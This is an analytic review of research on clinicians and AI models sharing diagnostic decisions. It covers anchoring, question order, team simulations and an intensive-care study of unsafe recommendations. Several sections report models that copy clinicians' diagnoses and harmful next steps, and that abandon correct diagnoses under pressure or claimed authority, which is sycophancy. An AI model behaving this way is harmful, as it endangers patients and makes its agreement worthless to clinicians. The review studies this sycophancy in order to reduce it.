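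The sample is small and covers only two of the six vignettes, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) reused this trial's data in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* and found the same pattern. The share of cases in which the model and clinician shared at least three diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once the model had the clinician's reasoning.

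A copied diagnosis can still be correct, and Everett and colleagues did not score the model's lists from the AI-second group, so nobody knows whether copying made those lists worse. It did make them less useful as a check. A list of five diagnoses that repeats the physician's three has room for only two new ones. The synthesis would then show the three repeated diagnoses as coming from both the physician and the model, which the physician could take for confirmation. In the survey afterwards, 97% of AI-second physicians agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own diagnoses, even though much of the agreement in that group came from copying. Among AI-first physicians, 96% agreed.

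### Anchoring on either side

The trial did not measure how strongly the AI-first physicians anchored on the model. Everett and colleagues suspect that these physicians did anchor on it, partly because of an earlier experiment with an image-reading system. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the image, while others recorded a provisional answer before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

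Radiologists who wrote down an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answer when it differed from the AI's, and in those cases they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also rated the AI as less useful. Writing down an answer first therefore seems to make clinicians less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start became only marginally more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also adopted its mistakes. The order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

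The physicians in the AI-second group were more willing to reconsider. Fourteen of the 43 wrote nothing to the model beyond the text they had to paste in, but all 14 changed some part of their answers. Perhaps a written critique gives a physician more reason to think again than a percentage beside an X-ray does. The procedure also required the physicians to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep their answers.

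These results leave a hospital with a dilemma, because either order gives the patient only one independent judgement. With AI-first, the model forms its opinion without the physician's influence, but the physician then sees the model's list while reasoning about the case. With AI-second, as Everett and colleagues ran it, the physician's first answer is independent, but the model's is not.

Some doctors already prefer to think first. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically said they developed their own ideas before using a language model to check or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". This habit protects the trainee's own judgement, but the check is much less useful if the trainee includes the suspected diagnosis in the question.

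### Letting both commit before either sees the other

The dilemma comes from what the physicians pasted into the system. The order in which a physician reads two opinions and the information that the model has when it writes its own are separate choices, and AI-second in this trial tied them together. A third design separates them:

1. The physician records a diagnosis and next steps in a form that the model cannot access.
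2. The model receives only the vignette and produces its own list, which the software stores.
3. The software shows each opinion to the other side, and a fresh request to the model, now with both lists, produces the synthesis.

*Diagnostic Teammate*, an anonymous demonstration website that cites the trial, works in roughly this way and makes two separate requests to the model. The site reports no test results, so it shows that the design is easy to build but not whether it helps.

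Some evidence seems to favour showing the AI's opinion early. In a meta-analysis of 52 studies on human–AI teams in health care, Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one party to the other (reported in Qian, 2026, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*). AI-first is closer to simultaneous review, so this finding agrees with the direction of the trial's results.

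The finding is weaker evidence than it seems against committing to an opinion first. A sequential hand-off can mean that one party finishes its part and passes the case on, but in the third design the physician weighs both opinions together at the end. That design could count as simultaneous review with an extra step at the start.

Deferring to the AI also raises a physician's average accuracy whenever the AI is the more accurate of the two. Suppose a physician and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 60, the physician in 25 and neither in 15. A physician who adopts the model's answer 80% of the time, regardless of its merits, will be right in 53 cases (80% of 60 plus 20% of 25), while one who adopts it 40% of the time will be right in 39. The more deferential physician scores higher but is no better at telling good advice from bad. A physician who could always tell would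 be right in 85 cases.

That ability seems to be rare. According to Qian, Liu and colleagues found that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. Likewise, both groups of physicians in Everett and colleagues' study beat the 75% baseline, but neither beat the model.

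*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that the averages were disappointing because the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn. An hour with at most six vignettes is little time to learn where a model tends to go wrong.

A trial that added the third design to the other two could also help explain why AI-second physicians made poorer final decisions. If physicians in the new group matched the AI-first group, the likelier cause would be that the model had copied its users and so had less to offer them. If they did no better than the AI-second group, the likelier cause would be physicians' attachment to their own first answers. Such a trial would have to be large, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference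 to be detected. Detecting a gap of 3 points instead of 10 would take roughly 2,500 cases, about 11 times the 225 that Everett and colleagues planned for. That would require some 700 physicians if each completed as many cases as in the original trial.

Committing first also takes time. AI-second physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case and AI-first physicians 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. In the Chinese clinics that used the PreA chatbot, consultations lasted three or four minutes, so clinicians would not be able to spend an extra minute and a half on most patients. A tumour board or a psychiatric case conference could more easily ask for written opinions in advance, at least for difficult cases.

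It would also be harder to keep the model's judgement independent on a ward than in this trial, where the researchers knew exactly when a physician's opinion entered the conversation. Even if the current physician's answer were withheld, the notes would still contain earlier colleagues' diagnoses, and the choice of tests would reflect what those colleagues suspected.

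## How a clinician's opinion changes the model's

Everett and colleagues left open whether copying physicians' diagnoses made the model's advice better or worse. Lopez and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, tested this with simulated clinicians. They gave models the same cases with good, poor or no advice from a colleague.

The 61 cases are Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published accounts of difficult patients in which doctors reason their way to a diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues kept the description of each patient and removed the doctors' reasoning. They then tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of these have adjustable reasoning settings, which control how much working the model writes out before it answers, so there were 21 configurations in all. Each one answered every case 20 times in each of three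 conditions, because a model can give different answers to the same question:

- Alone, the model received only the description of the patient.
- After expert reasoning, it also received a list of the diagnoses and next steps that the doctors in the published case had considered, including the correct diagnosis.
- After misleading reasoning, it received the same diagnoses without the correct one, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

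One patient had pernicious anaemia, which results from poor absorption of vitamin B12. The expert version listed it among six possible diagnoses and suggested a vitamin B12 test and a bone marrow biopsy. The misleading version left it out and suggested high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. The standing instructions, taken from the Tool to Teammate trial, told the model to analyse the case independently.

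To allow for coincidental matches, Lopez and colleagues measured content steering as a difference:

steering = overlap after seeing the clinician's list − overlap when the model works alone,

where overlap is the share of the clinician's items that appear in the model's answer. If a model names three of a doctor's six diagnoses when working alone and five after reading the list, the overlap rises from 50% to 83%, and steering is 33 percentage points. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether items matched, and a clinician checked a sample of its judgements.

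For the typical configuration, the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The average increase in diagnosis overlap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting to 49 points for Qwen3 without reasoning.

### When copying helps and when it hurts

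After reading an expert's reasoning, all 21 model configurations listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Part of this gain is repetition, since the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues say their design cannot separate repetition from better reasoning. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, so they probably did more than repeat the list, because they had to choose among its diagnoses. But the expert's next steps may have revealed the answer, as a vitamin B12 test does for pernicious anaemia.

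Misleading reasoning from a simulated clinician lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro was practically unaffected, while GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, from 56.6% to 26.8%. The clinician had not mentioned the correct diagnosis. The models probably left it out because diagnoses copied from the clinician took up places on a list limited to seven.

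The 20-point gain from showing the model what the doctor thinks comes entirely from cases in which the doctor had already listed the correct diagnosis, so it is less useful than a comparison with the 5-point loss suggests. A second opinion matters most when the doctor has missed the diagnosis. When the doctor's list lacked it, GPT-4o gave the correct diagnosis in 57 cases out of 100 working alone, but in only 27 after reading the list. These figures may overstate how well the model working alone would do when doctors really miss a diagnosis, because Lopez and colleagues deleted the answer from every list, however easy the case, and the diagnoses doctors really miss may also be harder for a model.

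One test of whether physicians' mistakes can mislead a model used answers that real physicians had written in the Tool to Teammate trial. In 25 of 92 answers, the physician had missed the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96% of runs when working alone on the same vignettes, but in only 61% after reading the physicians' answers. Nearly all of the fall came from one vignette, where the rate dropped from 90% to 2%, while three of the other four showed no change. Real mistakes can therefore mislead a model as badly as constructed ones, but they may do so mainly in a small number of cases that are hard to identify in advance.

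Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would make them harder to mislead. Lopez and colleagues' table marks a significant advantage on older cases for all four settings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after misleading reasoning, although they write that no model had one. On cases published by January 2025, the model's knowledge cutoff, the version without extended reasoning listed the correct diagnosis in 75% of runs alone and 76% after misleading reasoning. On later cases, the figures were 66% and 58.5%. Its average loss of about 3 points therefore came from the newer cases, where it lost 7.5 points. Patients on a ward are more like these newer cases, because no model has been trained on a published report of their diagnosis.

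### Harmful next steps

Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do on a World Health Organization scale. When two raters disagreed, the more severe rating counted. Of the 259 steps, 246 were potentially harmful. The table shows how many of these the models repeated after misleading reasoning, either at least once in 20 runs or in more than half of the runs.

| Possible harm | Number of steps | All configurations, at least once | All configurations, in most runs | GPT-4o, at least once | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), at least once |
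|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58% | 22% | 90% | 39% |
| Moderate | 99 | 55% | 23% | 88% | 34% |
| Severe | 61 | 41% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| Death | 27 | 32% | 5% | 78% | 11% |

Most models repeated fewer of the more dangerous steps, but GPT-4o repeated severe ones as often as mild ones. The "at least once" columns overstate the clinician's influence, because a model might suggest some of these steps anyway. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps was only about half a percentage point higher after seeing the clinician's misleading reasoning than when it worked alone, so it would probably have proposed most of the steps in its column without the clinician. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 percentage points, which suggests that it copied steps from the clinician. A doctor is less likely to notice this copying than open agreement such as "you are right, start steroids".

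### Arguing with the model

Clinicians also argue with a model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues simulated this by continuing the conversations in which the model, given expert reasoning, had listed the correct diagnosis. They asked the model to choose the single most likely diagnosis. A simulated clinician then disagreed, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly and for a plausible but wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The clinician gave five reasons from the case each time. In the pernicious anaemia case, the clinician once argued that the patient had cold agglutinin disease, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and cited an antibody test and an enlarged spleen.

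Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the model changed to the right one after the correct argument. Resilience is the share of initially right diagnoses that survived the wrong argument. A model that yields to everyone has high corrigibility and low resilience, and a stubborn one has the reverse. To see whether a model can tell good arguments from bad, one can subtract how often it yields to wrong arguments from how often it yields to right ones:

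discrimination = corrigibility − (100% − resilience).

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 25% | 19 points |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 54% | 41 points |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 93–94% | about 20 points |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 93% | 5 points |

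GPT-4o yielded to 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted both kinds. Corrigibility and resilience were measured on different cases, which may differ in difficulty, so the last column is only a rough guide.

A model that gives in to more wrong arguments could still be more useful if it also accepts more correct ones. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 gave in to only 6% or 7% of wrong arguments, compared with 46% for GPT-5 without reasoning. On a test of sycophancy alone, the two reasoning versions would score about equally, and far better than GPT-5 without reasoning. But suppose that a model is initially right in 60 cases out of 100, and that a clinician disputes 40 of its answers, correctly in 20 cases and wrongly in 20. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 without reasoning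 would gain about 17 correct answers and lose 9, ending with 68. With reasoning, it would gain about 5 and lose 1, ending with 64. GPT-4o would end with about 61.

The ranking changes if the clinician is usually wrong. If the clinician were right in only 5 of the 40 disputes, GPT-5 without reasoning would fall to 48 correct answers, while GPT-5 with reasoning would stay at about 59. A hospital choosing between them would need to know how often its clinicians are right when they disagree with the model, and this probably varies with specialty and experience.

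Models can also abandon a correct diagnosis without adopting the one they hear. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Another model played a patient who repeated a belief about the diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical facts. The nine included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both newer than any model Lopez and colleagues tested.

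When the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations. It adopted the patient's diagnosis in 15.7% and moved to a third diagnosis in about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% and adopted the patient's in 10.7%. Both models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style questions. Some of GPT-5.6 Luna's changes may reflect general instability, because it also changed its diagnosis fairly often when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question.

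The study by Manoranjan and colleagues is the closest available evidence on whether newer models have overcome the problem, but it doesn't replicate the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. The opinions came from simulated patients, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. The two newest of the nine models were the least sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, while an older open model, Gemma 3, did so half the time.

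### Unsupported claims and professional rank

Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with plausible wrong diagnoses, but had the clinician state the diagnosis without the five reasons. Most models gave up the right diagnosis less often. GPT-5 without reasoning, for example, did so in 16.5% of cases, down from 45.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the right diagnosis more often, in 73.9% of cases compared with 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 also did so more often, but the effect was smaller and appeared only without extended reasoning.

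Lopez and colleagues suggest that these models may examine stated reasons critically but accept a bare claim as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though their experiment can't confirm this. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found a similar pattern in five other models, over 1.2 million trials. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 8.7% of the time if the user cited no evidence and 5.7% if the user cited several invented sources. When the false claim was in the opening question, however, invented sources made the models more likely to accept it. The written reasoning showed the models scrutinising the sources more when they came after a first answer, which fits the explanation proposed for Claude.

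The pattern did not hold for one of the five models, Qwen2.5, which gave in more often when the challenge cited a single invented source. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a simulation of patients pressing for care in an emergency department, the type of pressure made little difference, and every persuasion tactic worked 30% to 36% of the time. Even a short objection from a doctor may sway a model. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, a patient who expressed mild doubt and named no disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations, averaged over the nine models.

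Ping and colleagues also varied who made the false claim. After a model had given its first answer, a self-described physician had 2.62 times a layperson's odds of getting it to give in. The ratio was 2.19 for medical students and only 1.23 for nurses. This resembles the authority gradient in human teams. The study tested only false claims, but if models also give less weight to nurses' correct objections than to doctors', nurses will find it harder to correct a model that is wrong.

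The effect of rank differs between experiments. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a preprint from May 2026, reports that five models gave in to 7.1% of challenges overall. They gave in most often to a medical student, at 19.3%, and more often to people in vulnerable roles than to people in positions of authority. The experiments used different models, questions and wording, so a hospital would have to test its own system to find out whose opinion influences it most.

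### Remedies and what they cost

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the model's answer before entering their own reasoning, at least when the model is as compliant as GPT-4o. They did not test this approach, but their results for models working alone give a rough estimate of how the first answer would perform. GPT-4o would list the correct diagnosis in 57% of cases, whether or not the doctor had thought of it. However, its first answer couldn't draw on the doctor's good ideas. It would also be protected from the doctor's mistakes only until discussion started, because GPT-4o gave up correct diagnoses almost every time a clinician argued against them.

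When the clinician's reasoning has to come first, the wording around it can help. Before the clinician's list, Lopez and colleagues added a short statement that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked the model to do its own analysis. They also tried changing the standing instructions to describe the user as inexperienced and highly prone to mistakes. They tested each change alone and both together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

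Without the prompts, misleading reasoning lowered the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three prompts eliminated both drops. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the statement of uncertainty raised the share from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it achieved alone. None of the prompts removed the benefit of expert reasoning, but they did little or nothing to help GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rank the correct diagnosis first.

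Apparently by mistake, the example of the uncertainty prompt in the article's supplement shows the expert's list, which includes the correct diagnosis, instead of the misleading list. Lopez and colleagues probably used the misleading list in the experiment itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time when it was actually given the expert's list.

The prompts also made the models repeat harmful next steps less often. Averaged over the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For steps that could cause death, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these potentially fatal steps at least once before the change and between 37.0% and 51.9% afterwards, depending on the prompt. There were only 27 such steps, so each counts for almost 4 percentage points and the apparent increase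 could be due to chance. Still, the results don't show that wording alone prevents the worst errors.

Changing a prompt is easy, but a hospital that routinely used this wording would be telling the model that an experienced consultant was unreliable. Lopez and colleagues found no loss of useful advice when the consultant's list came at the start, but they do not report whether the same wording makes a model reject a correct objection later. The warning about mistakes may also have more effect than the word "inexperienced", since medical students were the most persuasive users in the preprint on personas.

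A different remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of its answers. This lowers the figures for harmful steps from those in the "at least once" column of the earlier table to those in the "most runs" column. For steps that could cause death, the figure falls from 32% to 5%. Ten of the 21 configurations had no such steps left, but the figure was still 30% for GPT-4o and 33% for Llama 3.3.

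The comparison makes the filter look better than it would to a clinician who normally asks once. If a harmful step appears in a fraction p of a model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If p, the chance that a single run includes the step, is 5%, a clinician who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing it, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs includes it is 64%. The filter will almost certainly remove such a step. If p is 90%, the step will almost always pass the filter, so the clinician loses the one in ten chance of getting an answer without it. Repeating the question doesn't provide 20 independent opinions when every run reads the same misleading list.

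The filter also removes good advice. In the average configuration, 73.1% of the expert's 214 helpful steps appeared in most runs, so the filter would keep them. It would discard another 20.5%, and the remaining 6.4% never appeared. GPT-4o would keep 95.8% of the helpful steps and the Gemini models only 51% to 55%. The filter would therefore remove the most good advice from the models that copied the fewest harmful steps before filtering. A hospital would also have to pay for 20 answers to each question, or test whether fewer would do.

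More reasoning within a single answer helps some models resist a misleading list. GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 on its higher settings, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent benefit. The extra reasoning was slower and more expensive, and it made GPT-5 much less likely to accept correction, with corrigibility falling from 86% to 26%. A clinician could use such a model for a separate second opinion, but would often fail to correct its mistakes.

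In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) found that models with extended reasoning were accurate when nobody pressed them, but often used that reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from someone who claimed authority. A long written analysis is therefore poor evidence that the model has judged the clinician's idea independently.

Access to reliable information also helps, but less than one might expect. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the rate at which models gave in to a later challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The effect was larger when the false claim came in the opening question (3.7% to 1.3%). A hospital that connects its model to clinical guidelines should still expect some users to persuade the model to abandon those guidelines.

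Lopez and colleagues think a lasting solution will require changes to training, because developers have trained these models to please ordinary consumers. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can reduce a simpler form of compliance. Five models were given illogical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs were related, and they complied with up to 100% of them. Better prompts and further training on such requests led the models to refuse nearly all of them.

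Training a model to handle clinical disagreement is harder, because the model has to accept some objections and reject others. Manoranjan and colleagues found that a version of Gemma 3 with medical training changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations about a close but wrong alternative, compared with 79% for the ordinary version. But training that rewarded a model only for keeping its diagnosis could produce another model like Qwen3 with reasoning, which accepted only 12% of correct arguments. The training examples would need to include both clinicians who are right and clinicians who are wrong.

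## Simulated emergencies: what happens to team talk when an AI joins

The experiments so far mostly paired one clinician with one model and gave the clinician time to read the answer. In an emergency, several people examine the patient, prepare drugs and reason aloud at once, and anyone who turns to a screen briefly stops talking to the others. What they read may give the team something new to discuss, or settle the question before a colleague has spoken. Researchers study these moments in simulation suites, where a mannequin with a pulse and changing vital signs takes the patient's place.

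### Intensive-care teams and a self-adjusting ventilator

In an intensive-care team, a doctor who missed the moment when a patient's heartbeat slowed can ask the nurse who was there. This relies on what psychologists call transactive memory, in which each member of a group holds part of its knowledge and the members know who holds which part. Teams with a well-developed transactive memory perform better, according to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, though many teams overlook what a colleague knows.

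To see how a machine fits into such a system, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 physicians and nurses from a large Swiss teaching hospital. The researchers randomly divided the participants into 45 teams of four, and each team had to diagnose and treat one simulated patient with a heart attack, a collapsed lung after an accident, or septic shock.

The AI agent was a ventilator, a machine that breathes for the patient. It tracks measurements such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and muscle activity and adjusts the breaths automatically, which physicians and nurses used to do. It is not a language model and could not answer questions or propose a diagnosis. The study predates the use of language models in such teams. Staff got information from the ventilator by opening tabs on its screen, and they had nearly three years' experience with it on average.

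A trained observer watched the videos and gave each relevant remark or action one of five codes: asking a colleague for information, getting information from the ventilator, offering a new hypothesis, using other technology, or speaking up, which meant voicing doubt or contradicting a colleague. In one example of speaking up, a team member disputes a suspected build-up of fluid around the heart because the ventilator shows that the breaths are far too small and the right lung doesn't sound clear. People usually got information from the ventilator silently, so the observer had to infer this from what they did at the screen. A second observer coded a tenth of the data, and the two agreed well.

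Two intensive-care physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median. They then counted how often one behaviour came directly after another. In the higher-performing teams, speaking up made up about 8% of the coded events, so chance alone would put it next after about eight of every 100 uses of the ventilator's screen. The test compares the real count with that expectation:

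z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation expected by chance.

Values above 1.96 mean that the second behaviour followed the first significantly more often than chance would predict, and values below −1.96 mean that it followed significantly less often.

| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator, then new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
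| Ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Question to colleague, then new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Question to colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In *Human-AI teaming*, someone in the higher-performing teams was more likely to say something after the AI was consulted. These teams averaged 16.5 consultations per 20 minutes and the other teams averaged 19.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

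A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. As a rough check, dividing the gap between the two z-values by √2 gives about 3.0 for speaking up and 1.0 for new hypotheses, so only the difference in speaking up is convincing. (The article prints a p-value of 0.012 for the z-value of 1.55, which is probably a misprint, since the correct value is about 0.12.) The test also treats all 9,850 coded events as independent, although each team contributed about 220 of them, and a few outspoken teams could account for much of the pattern.

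The negative values do not show that asking a colleague stifles ideas, because the analysis looked only at the very next coded event, and a question to a colleague usually leads to an answer and perhaps another question. The negative values are also partly a result of arithmetic. If speaking up follows the ventilator more often than expected from its share of events, it must follow something else less often.

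The study also does not show that the ventilator made anyone speak up, because the researchers did not assign some teams to use it and others to go without. A nurse who already doubts the diagnosis may check the screen for evidence before objecting. Strong teams may also make better use of every source they have. Bienefeld and colleagues say that only a randomized trial could establish the cause. They suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt that rests on a machine's data, but warn that staff might then keep their other doubts to themselves. An ordinary heart monitor might help in the same way, and the researchers report no sequences for the other technology they coded.

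### Finnish students with ChatGPT on a laptop

In a Finnish trial, a language model seems to have had the opposite effect on conversation. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) describes 41 final-year students working in eight teams at Vaasa Central Hospital. The researchers gave four randomly chosen teams a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model that was free to use. Nobody taught the students how to question it. They typed short factual questions, always in Finnish.

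Every team worked through the same 18 scenarios. A short video introduced each one, and the students then treated a mannequin or a model of a body part and answered questions. For a collapsed lung, they read an X-ray, explained how to insert a chest tube, and inserted one into a cardboard model. A facilitator recorded whether each answer was correct, timed it, and rated the team's collaboration from 1 to 5.

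The four teams with ChatGPT scored 3, 3, 4 and 5 for teamwork, and the four without it all scored 5 (P = .08). Facilitators noticed that students with the laptop often turned to it or read its output silently, and that these teams tended to leave decisions to the model without enough discussion or checking. The other teams talked through the cases.

All eight teams gave correct answers in 14 of the scenarios. The other four were as follows:

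| Task | Correct without ChatGPT | Correct with ChatGPT | Median time without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how to fix a broken shinbone with a metal nail | 3 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 | 45 / 44.5 seconds |
| Identify and rank common complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 82.5 / 133 seconds |
| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 36 / 25 seconds |
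| List what each compartment of the lower leg contains | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 13.5 / 20 seconds |

Across all 18 scenarios, teams without ChatGPT were correct 67 times out of 72 and teams with it 60 times (P = .06). Response times were about the same overall. Gustafsson and colleagues think this is because consulting the model often replaced discussion instead of adding to it. On the chest-surgery question, all the teams with ChatGPT answered incorrectly and were somewhat faster than the others, although none of the differences in response time were statistically significant.

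On every task, the four teams with ChatGPT were either all right or all wrong, while the other teams split on three tasks. Perhaps the ChatGPT teams asked the model similar questions and accepted similar answers. That would be the same kind of correlated error as in the earlier calculation about a doctor and a model, but across four teams that never met. The researchers did not keep the students' questions or the model's replies, so nobody can check this explanation.

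Eight teams are too few to establish any of this. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and in 10 of them the three scores below 5 all land in the same group, so a split as uneven as the trial's would arise by chance 14% of the time. With four teams in each group, this method can only give a significant result if every team in one group scores below every team in the other. The reported P = .08 matches a t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, but five of these eight scores are identical.

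The facilitators also knew which teams had ChatGPT, because they could see the laptop. Even a fair rater would probably have given those teams lower scores, since the scale rewards verbal participation and turn-taking, and students who are reading aren't talking. The scores therefore confirm that the teams talked less, but they are poor evidence that the teams worked together less well in other ways. Gustafsson and colleagues developed the scale for their own course and had not validated it. They named no primary outcome in advance and registered the study on 15 April 2025, the last day of data collection. *Large Language Models in Surgical Escape Room Simulations*, apparently an earlier account of the same trial, reports that the sessions had ended by 11 March.

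The wrong answers are harder to interpret because the prompts were in Finnish. Students reported inaccuracies, and the researchers noticed several factual errors in the model's Finnish output. A stronger model or English prompts might have produced better answers, but that would not necessarily have restored the conversation. A team that silently reads a correct answer still loses the chance to hear from a student who noticed something about the patient that nobody typed in.

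A small model, used in Finnish by untrained students, showed no sign of improving decisions and probably made the teams quieter. It is unknown whether talking less caused the wrong answers, because the teams with ChatGPT also received some bad information. A comparison group with a laptop and an ordinary trauma guideline would help to separate the two possible causes, and would also show whether any screen makes teams quieter. The students still said they would be willing to use a language model in future training.

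Transactive memory is one way to understand the difference between the two studies. A team can use a colleague's knowledge well only if it has a fair idea of what that colleague knows, and Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that the same holds for an AI. The Swiss staff had learned over years what information their ventilator could give them. The Finnish students had no good way to predict that ChatGPT would be useful for leg anatomy but not for the operation to repair the leg.

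### One physician, one nurse and an unsafe dose

The Imperial College London study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) had 38 intensive-care physicians treat six simulated patients with sepsis, one physician at a time. A member of the research team played the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and said whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion. They then saw the AI's recommendation and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

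The researchers had invented the six recommendations themselves, and two were unsafe. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure. The physicians believed the system was real and that its developers had tested it successfully on past data, but not yet on new patients.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The article's abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion and would not have stopped the dose. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, about six of them without the physician asking for help.

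These physicians seem to have resisted bad advice much better than those in the Lahore trial, but the Lahore errors were subtle, whereas the Imperial researchers defined unsafe advice as an extreme dose. The Imperial physicians had also settled on their own dose before seeing the AI's, so a wildly different number would stand out.

Stopping 29% of safe recommendations could matter more in practice, where most advice should be safe. If five in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who stopped them at the same rates as in this study would stop about four of the unsafe ones and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Not all of those 28 decisions would be mistakes, because doctors disagree about dosing in sepsis. In this study, they chose widely different doses for the same patient before the AI had any influence.

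*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the physicians looked, recorded with eye-tracking glasses and measured in fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as how the AI expected a change of dose to affect the risk of death. Each received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the study had too few participants to rule out a real one. How much physicians looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

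Physicians also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians were not trying to work out why the AI might be wrong. But they may have had no need to look again, since they had examined the patient minutes earlier and could see that the AI's dose was far from their own.

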